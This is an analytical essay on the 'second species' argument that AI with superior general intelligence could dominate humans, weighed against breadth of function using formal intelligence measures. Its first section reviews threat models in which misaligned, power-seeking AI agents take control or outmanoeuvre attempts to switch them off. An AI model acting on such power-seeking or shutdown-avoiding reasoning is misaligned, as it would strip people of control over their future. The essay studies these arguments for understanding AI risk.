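# Does superior general intelligence, rather than breadth of function, threaten human dominance?

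## The argument from human dominance over other species

A gorilla is far stronger than a human, yet gorillas' survival depends mainly on how much forest humans clear, whether they hunt, and which reserves they fund. Gorillas have no comparable influence over humans. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) attribute this imbalance to a difference in general intelligence, the capacity to learn and solve new problems across many domains. They infer that machines with more general intelligence than humans could leave humans similarly dependent on the machines' decisions. They often add, usually without much argument, that a machine that merely performs a great many functions could not do the same.

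In this discussion, one party dominates another when its choices largely determine what happens to the other and the reverse is not true. The other party is subordinate. Neither word implies cruelty. Gorillas in a well-run national park are still subordinate, because people could close the park.

In a 2024 Taipei Times column, Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School notes that humans and gorillas share almost 98 percent of their genes and that their lineages split about 10 million years ago. Campanella adds that the ancestors of gorillas produced a rival by pure chance, whereas humans would be producing theirs on purpose.

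### Narrow systems, general intelligence and agents

A narrow system performs well in one domain or a few. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Narrowness comes in degrees, and some later algorithms learned more than one game, though still only games. A 2015 algorithm learned dozens of Atari video games using only the score and the pixels on the screen. In 2017 the company DeepMind created AlphaZero, which learned chess from scratch, and the same algorithm then learned the board game Go. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts these cases in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book *The Precipice*, and finds the generality more impressive than the strength of play.

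Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose general intelligence at least matches a human's, but writers set the threshold differently. A 2016 survey that Ord cites asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a standard of performance. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo takes "more intelligent than humans" to mean much better at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. His standard concerns how a system comes to perform well and does not mention breadth of function, which is the number and variety of tasks a system can already perform.

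Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly avoid the term AGI because it has so many meanings. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers two replacements. "Superhuman AI" has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees, and is better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still do better on a few tasks. "Superintelligent AI" is so far ahead that no person or real group of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. The more usual definition of superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Yudkowsky and Soares set a higher bar by including groups, since an army or a research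 community can do things that no single genius can.

None of these terms describes what a system wants. The literature uses the word "agent" for that. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely describes agents as things that pursue objectives, guided by models of the world. For example, someone who wants to be in New York buys a ticket, double-checks the departure time and wakes early to pack. Animals can be agents too, so people have long created new agents by breeding dogs. Intelligence and agency are separable, at least in theory, because one can describe a machine that answers any question better than a human expert would but pursues no objectives. Whether anyone could build such a machine is disputed.

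### From Butler to the second species

The comparison with animals is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863, the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*). Butler predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. In the letter, which is satire, he reasoned that people mostly treat their animals kindly, so humanity might live better under the machines than it had in the wild. He described subordination without extinction, a possibility that later, grimmer versions of the argument tend to leave out.

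Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He supposed that machines could learn to think, expected them to outstrip human powers soon afterwards, and concluded that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. The lecture brought the idea into computing and tied it to machines that learn. Turing spent only a sentence or two on the step from better thinking to control, and much of the later literature is an attempt to justify it.

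The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also wrote, in a line included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

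Good's definition combines breadth of function with superior intelligence, since it describes a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. But the intelligence explosion requires superiority in only one of those activities, the design of machines.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom based the case on what had made humans dominant, which Turing and Good did not do in the passages above. Bostrom wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and that humans owe their position to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack. If machine brains come to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would depend on the machines, as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom added that humans have one advantage the gorillas never had, because humans make the first move. Bostrom attributed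 human dominance over animals to "some capabilities" of the brain but used "general intelligence" when discussing machines, so the reader has to supply the claim that these are the same thing.

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2015 talk, this time describing a conflict between two parties, one of which can foresee the other's moves. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the talk ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss). Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals, who had reason to, never flicked the off switch on humanity. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

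In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named this comparison the gorilla problem. As AI Impacts quotes Russell, the open problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world shared with machines far more intelligent than they are. Supremacy and autonomy are separate things to lose, since a people can give up first place and still run its own affairs. Campanella, for one, would rather preserve autonomy than supremacy.

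In 2020, Ngo called this the "second species" argument. According to this argument, if AIs become more capable than humans and do not want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defended a version with four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes humans do not want; and the development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. Only the first premise mentions intelligence, while the second and third concern goals. Ngo claimed a significant chance that all four come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, but conceded that AI development and human evolution are not fully analogous.

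Ord accepted the comparison but saw a gap in it. He argued that humanity's unique position is a direct result of its unique mental abilities, and that humans would give up first place in intelligence if they created an AGI that surpassed them in almost every domain. He did not find this very alarming by itself, since humans could try to keep control in many ways. He was worried because the few researchers working on plans to keep control were finding them far harder than they had expected.

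Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state the boldest version of the argument. The first chapter of their book is titled *Humanity's Special Power*, and in the supplement they describe that power as whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets, centrifuges and cities. They do not claim to know what it consists of, but they expect AI to acquire it fully at some point and then surpass humans. They also expect powerful AIs to have goals of their own, because stubborn pursuit of goals is useful in a wide range of tasks. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they conclude that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. They consider superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, since a less intelligent AI could do it.

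### The argument in six steps

AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, condenses all this into three steps. Humans dominate other animals primarily through superior cognitive abilities. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to theirs, control of the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future worth having will be lost. AI will be that species. The summary is fair, but its second step covers a lot of ground. It passes from an explanation of human dominance to a law about any two parties, then to an actual loss of control, and then to a judgement about the worth of what follows. It also leaves out the contrast with breadth. A longer version keeps these apart:

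1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because of superior general intelligence, not because of strength or any particular set of skills.
3. What explains dominance between species would also hold between machines and humans.
4. Machines can come to exceed humans in general intelligence.
5. Such machines would therefore be in a position to dominate humans.
6. Breadth of function without superior general intelligence would not put machines in that position.

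The first two steps are about the past, and biology, archaeology and history bear on them. According to step 2, humans are dominant because of their general intelligence, and a list of particular skills, such as speech, toolmaking or throwing, would not explain their dominance equally well. Bostrom's wording leaves the reader to identify general intelligence as the cause.

Step 3 extends the explanation from animals to machines. It is the least often stated of the six steps and probably the most often attacked, partly because humans will design the machines, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. Carlsmith, who shares much of the worry, calls the animal argument suggestive but "far from airtight".

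Step 4 is only a claim about what is possible, and it gives no date. It also requires less than superintelligence, since a machine can exceed humans without greatly exceeding them. Step 5 is the conclusion, which is meant to follow from steps 2, 3 and 4.

Step 6 does not follow from steps 1 to 5. Those steps present superior general intelligence as enough to put machines in a position to dominate, while step 6 is the claim that breadth of function cannot do so. Evidence that one thing is enough for a result does not show that nothing else is. Lightning starts forest fires, for example, but so do matches. Step 2, which denies that any particular set of skills explains human dominance, does not fill this gap because it covers only what happened among animals. No animal ever combined superhuman performance at thousands of tasks with poor general intelligence, and step 6 is about competitors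 that do.

So a person can accept everything up to step 5 and reject step 6 without contradiction. Carlsmith's report shows what such a position could look like. The systems that concern Carlsmith must plan, understand what power over humans would gain them, and outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system could pass this test without surpassing humans at everything. Ngo's opening statement leaves the same possibility open, since it refers to AIs overtaking humans at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". If those tasks are few enough, and if developers can train machines for them one at a time, a machine might reach the position in step 5 without the general intelligence in step 4. Carlsmith also acknowledges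 in a footnote that the broader picture of intelligent agents transforming the world may need a fuller automation of human cognition than this test requires.

Conversely, someone who thinks that no machine could threaten human control will accept step 6 and reject step 5. The thesis needs both steps, because it claims that superior general intelligence threatens human dominance and that breadth of function does not.

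### "In a position to dominate"

Step 5 is the claim that the machines would be in a position to dominate humans, not that they will. A party is in that position if it could, by trying, make its choices decisive for the other. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates their premise that a superintelligent AI would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to from their premise that it almost surely will want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. According to the reviewer, the book also assumes, with little argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. A reader who doubts this can fully accept the first premise and still expect a superintelligence that only answers questions.

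Most writers in this tradition think the outcome depends on more than a machine's ability to dominate humans. For Good it also depends on whether the machine is docile, and for Ord on whether humans find ways to keep control. Ngo requires large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. Carlsmith adds the hypothesis that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. This hypothesis is part of a six-premise argument that runs from the feasibility of such systems to existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Those figures include the chance that nobody builds such systems in time, so they do not measure only how likely the systems would be to take control once built.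 They do show that a person can take the ability very seriously and still think the outcome unlikely.

Dominance also does not determine how the dominant party will use it. Humans could exterminate the remaining mountain gorillas but have chosen to protect them. The horses and dogs in Butler's example live in reasonable comfort under human dominance, but the passenger pigeon died out under it.

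## How general intelligence differs from having many functions

Step 6 of the argument contrasts breadth of function with general intelligence, so the two must be different. Breadth of function is the range of tasks a system can perform now, which a tester can measure roughly by listing tasks and checking which ones the system performs. General intelligence concerns what the system could come to do, including with problems its makers never thought of. A tester can't determine this from a list of tasks, because someone has already thought of every problem on it.

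Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but a human who has seen both structures can imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it. An animal with both instincts would have twice the repertoire of a bee, but it would still never build the honeycombed dam unless that instinct also evolved.

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one should judge generality by how much something learns rather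 than how much it knows.

Suppose Alice memorised a route for every possible trip between 50 destinations in a town, 2,450 in all (50 starting points times 49 end points). She would do as well as Beth on any driving test there until a bridge closed. Beth would then look for another way on her map, while Alice would have to learn a replacement for every route that crossed the bridge. Two systems can therefore have the same breadth of function but differ in general intelligence, and the difference may not show until circumstances change.

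Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define this formally because they have no way to quantify the challenges and environments involved, but other researchers have attempted a formal definition.

### Formal definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Its universal intelligence is

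$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so simpler environments count more. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of V over all environments in E.

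The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that habitually preferred such complicated rules would do badly in the environments with the most weight.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, and is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, repeats the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would lose every chess game against Deep Blue, yet it has more universal intelligence because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. The formula measures performance, so it formally belongs with the tests of what a system can do,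 but in practice an agent can't perform well in so many unknown environments without learning.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition, leaving practical tests for later. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more awkward problem, which is that a suitable choice of reference computer can make any single environment determine almost the whole score. With a reference computer built around chess, Deep Blue could outrank the crude learner. A rule for choosing the reference computer, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states, would limit this effect, but the formula does not include one.

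In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning. He argues that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of a task or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that stores situations with the right response to each and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. Given enough data, such a table could master any video game but handle almost nothing else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

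In Chollet's view, adding tasks does not solve this. If developers know all the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, so a test with more tasks just measures more skills.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. For systems that only need to become good enough at each task, the formula is

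$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

T is a task, θ<sub>T</sub> is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω<sub>T</sub> is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and P<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that course. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the shortest adequate solution that still has to be found, given the system's initial state and the simplest program that fits the training. P, for priors, is the share of the solution present in the system at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale.

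Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7, the fraction is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first is therefore four times as intelligent on this task, even though both are equally skilled at it.

Chollet does not offer this as the only correct definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. The doubt is reasonable, because people usually call someone intelligent partly for what they have already worked out, and a competitor's existing knowledge matters in a contest however inefficiently they learned it.

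Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can learn to do tasks or can do them without further learning. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it concerns what systems can do, within a limited scope, rather than what they can learn. The paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it learns.

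| Notion | Learning or doing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of function | Doing | Whatever tasks the tester lists |
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Doing, though agents need to learn in order to do well | All computable environments with bounded reward |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Learning | Tasks within human experience |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning | Everything humans can do, plus useful tasks they cannot |

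The second axis, scope, matters because the ability to learn can itself be narrow. For example, a program might learn any board game in an hour but be unable to learn anything else. General intelligence requires both the ability to learn and wide scope.

### Whether generality is only broad performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of language models do not need the concept of intelligence. They point out that the fields that study intelligence have never agreed on what it is, and that tests of it poorly predict usefulness. The models that do best on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed, are not reliably the ones that people prefer when they compare answers or that do best at practical tasks.

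They suggest measuring generality instead, which they define as

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

M is a model, t is a task, and f<sub>M</sub>(t) is the model's score on that task, from 0 to 1. Q, the task environment, sets how likely each task is to come up, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks drawn from Q. The formula has no term for a hidden trait. People who are good at one thing are often good at others, but Dhar and colleagues think that overlap between the tasks could explain this, and that by Occam's razor we should not add intelligence as a further cause.

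If generality were only performance over a wide range of tasks, superior general intelligence would just be superior performance over that range. It would then be no different from breadth of function, which would undermine step 6.

In their main illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The "generality engineer" trains the robot for average performance across all three sports, and its learned representation transfers flexibly between them. The "stability engineer" assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The "realism engineer" assumes a single underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands.

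This example shows less than Dhar and colleagues think. Only the generality engineer's robot trained for polo, and nobody tests either robot on a fourth sport. The successful robot's learned representation also explains why it is good at several sports, and it looks a lot like the hidden trait that the example was supposed to make unnecessary. If the three sports conflict too much for one athletic intelligence, it is hard to see why one shared representation can serve them all.

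A robot's average score across the three sports does not show how well it would do at a fourth. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at each of the three by switching between separate programs, and another scores 0.9 at each because it has learned how balls and bodies move. Both have a generality of 0.9. If squash is then added with equal weight, and without further training the first robot scores 0 at it and the second scores 0.5, their averages fall to 0.675 and 0.8.

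Dhar and colleagues could reply that Q may contain any task, including "learn squash in an hour". An average over enough tasks of that kind would measure learning without assuming a hidden trait. This seems right. Step 6 requires a difference between performing prepared tasks and mastering unprepared ones, but the second ability could come from a collection of mechanisms as well as from a single one.

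They also argue from learning theory that averaging over n independent tasks reduces an estimate's error by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would give an estimate ten times as precise as one task would. But the estimate applies only to further tasks drawn from the same environment Q. In a struggle for control, each side has a reason to confront the other with problems from outside Q.

### Hard cases

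A chat window could connect to a thousand narrow programs, such as one that plays chess and another that translates Finnish, with a switch sending each request to the right program. A user whose requests all fell within the programs' functions would think the system remarkably versatile. Legg and Hutter discuss a smaller version, a computer with separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, which might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else. IQ tests work on humans partly because a human is not a collection of programs written for the test. Chollet would say that the intelligence here belongs to the programmers. He looks for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before, which the thousand programs lack.

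Things get less clear when a problem calls for several programs at once. A thousand programs make 499,500 pairs, and the developers could hardly write rules for combining every pair. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay that questions how feasible general intelligence is, suggests that networking very different specialists into a generalist may be hard. A commenter on the essay gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Separate programs could advise on seeking royal funding, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, but something has to decide how much time to give each task.

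If the switch can make that sort of decision for problems nobody anticipated, the collection does have general intelligence, much of it in the switch. Another commenter suspects that human generality works somewhat like this, through a "skill acquisition module" that produces specialised modules as needed. So a system made of narrow parts can still be general. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a system of systems.

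The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that passes for human in a written conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it performed well enough in enough environments, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. But Chollet's formula gives it an intelligence of 0, because a table that contains the whole solution from the start has priors of 1 and leaves a generalization difficulty of 0.

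On the question of dominance, Legg and Hutter have the stronger position. A machine that had stored the winning response to everything people might do would defeat them without learning anything, which in principle refutes step 6. But nobody could build that machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Somebody would also have to know the right responses before storing them. A real machine that performs well in more situations than anyone could list must be working out some of its responses, so very great breadth is evidence of some general intelligence. Performing well on a thousand tasks is not enough, since a machine could do that with a separate program for each task.

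The reverse case is a machine that can learn anything but takes a century to learn each skill. It has wide scope but very little efficiency. Chollet's measure of experience penalises this slowness directly. If a fast learner learns what it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course and a slow learner needs all hundred, the measure counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one.

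Legg and Hutter give an example in which an agent gains by exploring for longer. One agent quickly finds a way to earn about 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the explorer is behind, with 36 against 90, but after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. But the century-long learner could win only if its rivals did not improve for centuries. It is generally intelligent in the sense of having wide scope, yet it does not threaten anyone who learns faster.

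Deep Blue beats a seven-year-old at chess every time, but it could not play even checkers, which the child can learn in an afternoon. A tax lawyer is a different kind of specialist, a general learner like the child but with decades more experience. Children learn constantly but control almost nothing, which shows how little general intelligence achieves by itself. A machine that learned better than any human would likewise need experience before it could dominate anyone, unless it started with a large repertoire of skills. Breadth and general intelligence are different, but a dangerous machine would probably have both.

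Some commentators on AI treat generality as separate from intelligence. They hold that someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and that chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans but nearly as general, since animals also perceive, move and learn from their mistakes in real time. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) implies otherwise. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, a more intelligent creature can learn a wider range of skills and is therefore more general. Generality is then a matter of degree, and chimpanzees have less of it than humans.

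Part of this disagreement is about how to count domains. Chimpanzees cover about the same domains as humans if the domains are perception, movement and social life, but not if they include metallurgy and law. The finer count is more useful for explaining dominance, because humans control the world partly through metallurgy and law. Even if the commentators are right, step 2 only needs rewording to say that humans dominate because they have more of something many animals share. That gives little reassurance about machines, since it suggests that someone who built an artificial mouse could get most of the rest of human intelligence by making it bigger.

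### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised, however general it feels to us. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because human brains lack the speed and memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

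Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Such a system resembles a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and he regards human brains and today's AI foundation models as approximate versions of one. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

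Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reply in their paper that they have not confused the two notions and that humans have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a "tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

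The point about resources is good. Hassabis's definition sets no limit on time, so the machine that needs a century to learn each skill counts as being as general as a human. The argument about the sliver is less convincing. There are about 10<sup>308</sup> different rules for turning the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no, and no brain or computer could represent more than a tiny fraction of them. But nearly all those rules are arbitrary lists with no pattern to learn. If failing to master them counts against generality, every possible machine fails too, and the test cannot distinguish a human from Deep Blue.

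Both sides of the dispute accept the often-cited No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that no learning method does better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter answer that universal intelligence does not weight all problems equally. Chollet notes that the physical universe does not present them equally either.

Chollet nevertheless agrees with LeCun about how specialised humans are. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest point. They can hardly solve shape puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but they would be helpless on Venus. He concludes that human generality is real "only in a limited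 sense".

The remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology. Humans can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, but there is also much they cannot learn. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is semantics and reply that semantics matters when a field is choosing its goal. That may be a good reason for researchers to stop using the term AGI, but the concept is still meaningful. As Legg and Hutter observe, if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had extensively reworked it. LeCun and his co-authors call what Kasparov has adaptability, and the argument about dominance would work equally well with that word.

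People draw the same distinction when discussing current systems. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, thinks that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience.

### How much generality the argument needs

To dominate gorillas, humans only had to be better at learning the things that mattered, not able to think in four dimensions. Likewise, step 4 requires only that machines have more general intelligence than humans, and a machine could meet that condition while being very bad at most conceivable problems. LeCun's objection to absolute generality therefore doesn't refute the argument. Superhuman adaptable intelligence, as Goldfeder and colleagues define it, would easily satisfy step 4, since it could learn to beat humans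 at anything humans do.

Extra generality is a threat, however, only if it covers the relevant tasks. A machine that learned seven-dimensional geometry far faster than any human, but learned nothing about engineering or persuasion, would have abilities that humans lack without threatening anyone. Chollet's formula accounts for this by having the evaluator assign each task a value, ω<sub>T</sub>, which Chollet admits is subjective. For a question about control, the high-value tasks are those through which people gain and keep control.

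The relevant comparison for a machine is also with humanity and its tools and institutions, rather than with one unaided brain. Carlsen cannot match a chess computer, but humans built the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that humans outfly falcons and outdive sperm whales in machines of their own design. Chollet agrees that people gain generality when they work together and use tools, though he thinks the gain is incremental and never reaches universality.

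Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, with limited resources, a system that does both protein folding and laundry folding is unlikely to beat a specialist at protein folding unless it contains something like that specialist. This may well be true, but it may not help the human side, because a general system can build or operate the specialist, as people do with chess programs. The argument is a stronger objection to step 6, because it suggests that a narrow system may be the least resource-intensive way to reach superhuman performance at a dangerous task.

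A machine could also learn some things faster than people and others more slowly. Whether it had more general intelligence than humans would then depend on which tasks one counted and how one weighted them.

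## What it means to be superior in general intelligence

Step 4 of the argument is that machines can come to exceed humans in general intelligence. This is easy to understand if a machine is better than humans at everything. But in most pairs of minds, each can do things the other can't, so ranking them requires deciding how much a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, proposes calling a mind general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, since no mind with limited resources can succeed at everything. Someone who can do every easy sum but no hard ones has a limit in arithmetic but no gaps, unlike someone who gets a few very hard sums right and often fails at easy ones.

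### Capability and generality as measures

The method begins with a graph. Difficulty, h, runs along the horizontal axis, and the curve ψ(h) gives the share of tasks of difficulty h at which the agent succeeds, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and at nothing harder has a capability of 5.

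An average score would be simpler, but it depends on which tasks the tester includes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* with the language model Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62 percent of about 3,800 natural science questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the model's average would fall below 40 percent. Its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change, so neither would the curve or the area under it.

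The second measure, spread, shows how far an agent's successes are from being packed into the easy end of the scale:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh \qquad\qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when the agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty Ψ and at none beyond it. M is then Ψ²/2 and the spread S is 0. Both rise if the agent swaps an easy success for a hard one. Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite for an agent with no gaps, and we can call such an agent fully general.

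Suppose three agents face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 60 percent of tasks at every level | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| C | Everything up to 7, nothing harder | 7 | 24.5 | 0 | Infinite |

B's spread is the square root of 2M − Ψ², which is √(60 − 36) = √24, or about 4.9. A more typical agent might solve every task up to difficulty 4 and half of the tasks from 4 to 8. Its capability would also be 6, but its spread would be only 2.

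B has more capability than A, yet it fails 40 percent of the easiest tasks, all of which A solves. C solves everything A solves and more. C also beats B on both measures, but B solves 60 percent of the tasks between 7 and 10, and C solves none of them.

The curve does not show which 60 percent B solves. B might solve everything in three domains out of five and nothing in the other two, or it might fail at random across all five. Both versions would get the same score, but the difference would matter a great deal to a competitor.

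### When more capability guarantees superiority

If two agents are both fully general, the one with more capability solves every task the other solves, because a fully general agent by definition solves everything up to its limit. This is not guaranteed if either agent has gaps. B has more capability than A, but its gaps include easy tasks that A solves. C has more capability than B, but B's successes are spread so widely that some are beyond C's limit.

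Even an agent with a higher curve may be unable to do everything another agent can. Suppose there are ten tasks at some level, and one agent solves tasks 1 to 5 while another solves tasks 5 to 10. The second agent has the higher success rate, 60 percent against 50, but it can't do four of the tasks that the first can. Hernández-Orallo points out that to be sure one agent can do everything another can, one has to check that it succeeds at every task up to the hardest one the other ever manages.

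"Superior general intelligence" can therefore mean that a machine has more total capability than humans, or that it can do everything humans can do and more. The usual definition of superintelligence is close to the second, stronger meaning. People could not beat a machine that was superior in that sense by finding an easy task at which it fails. A machine that was superior only in total might be like B, and people could look for its gaps, as ordinary players did with OpenAI Five. But it would also be able to do some things far better than any human, and whether its gaps or its strengths mattered more would depend on the contest.

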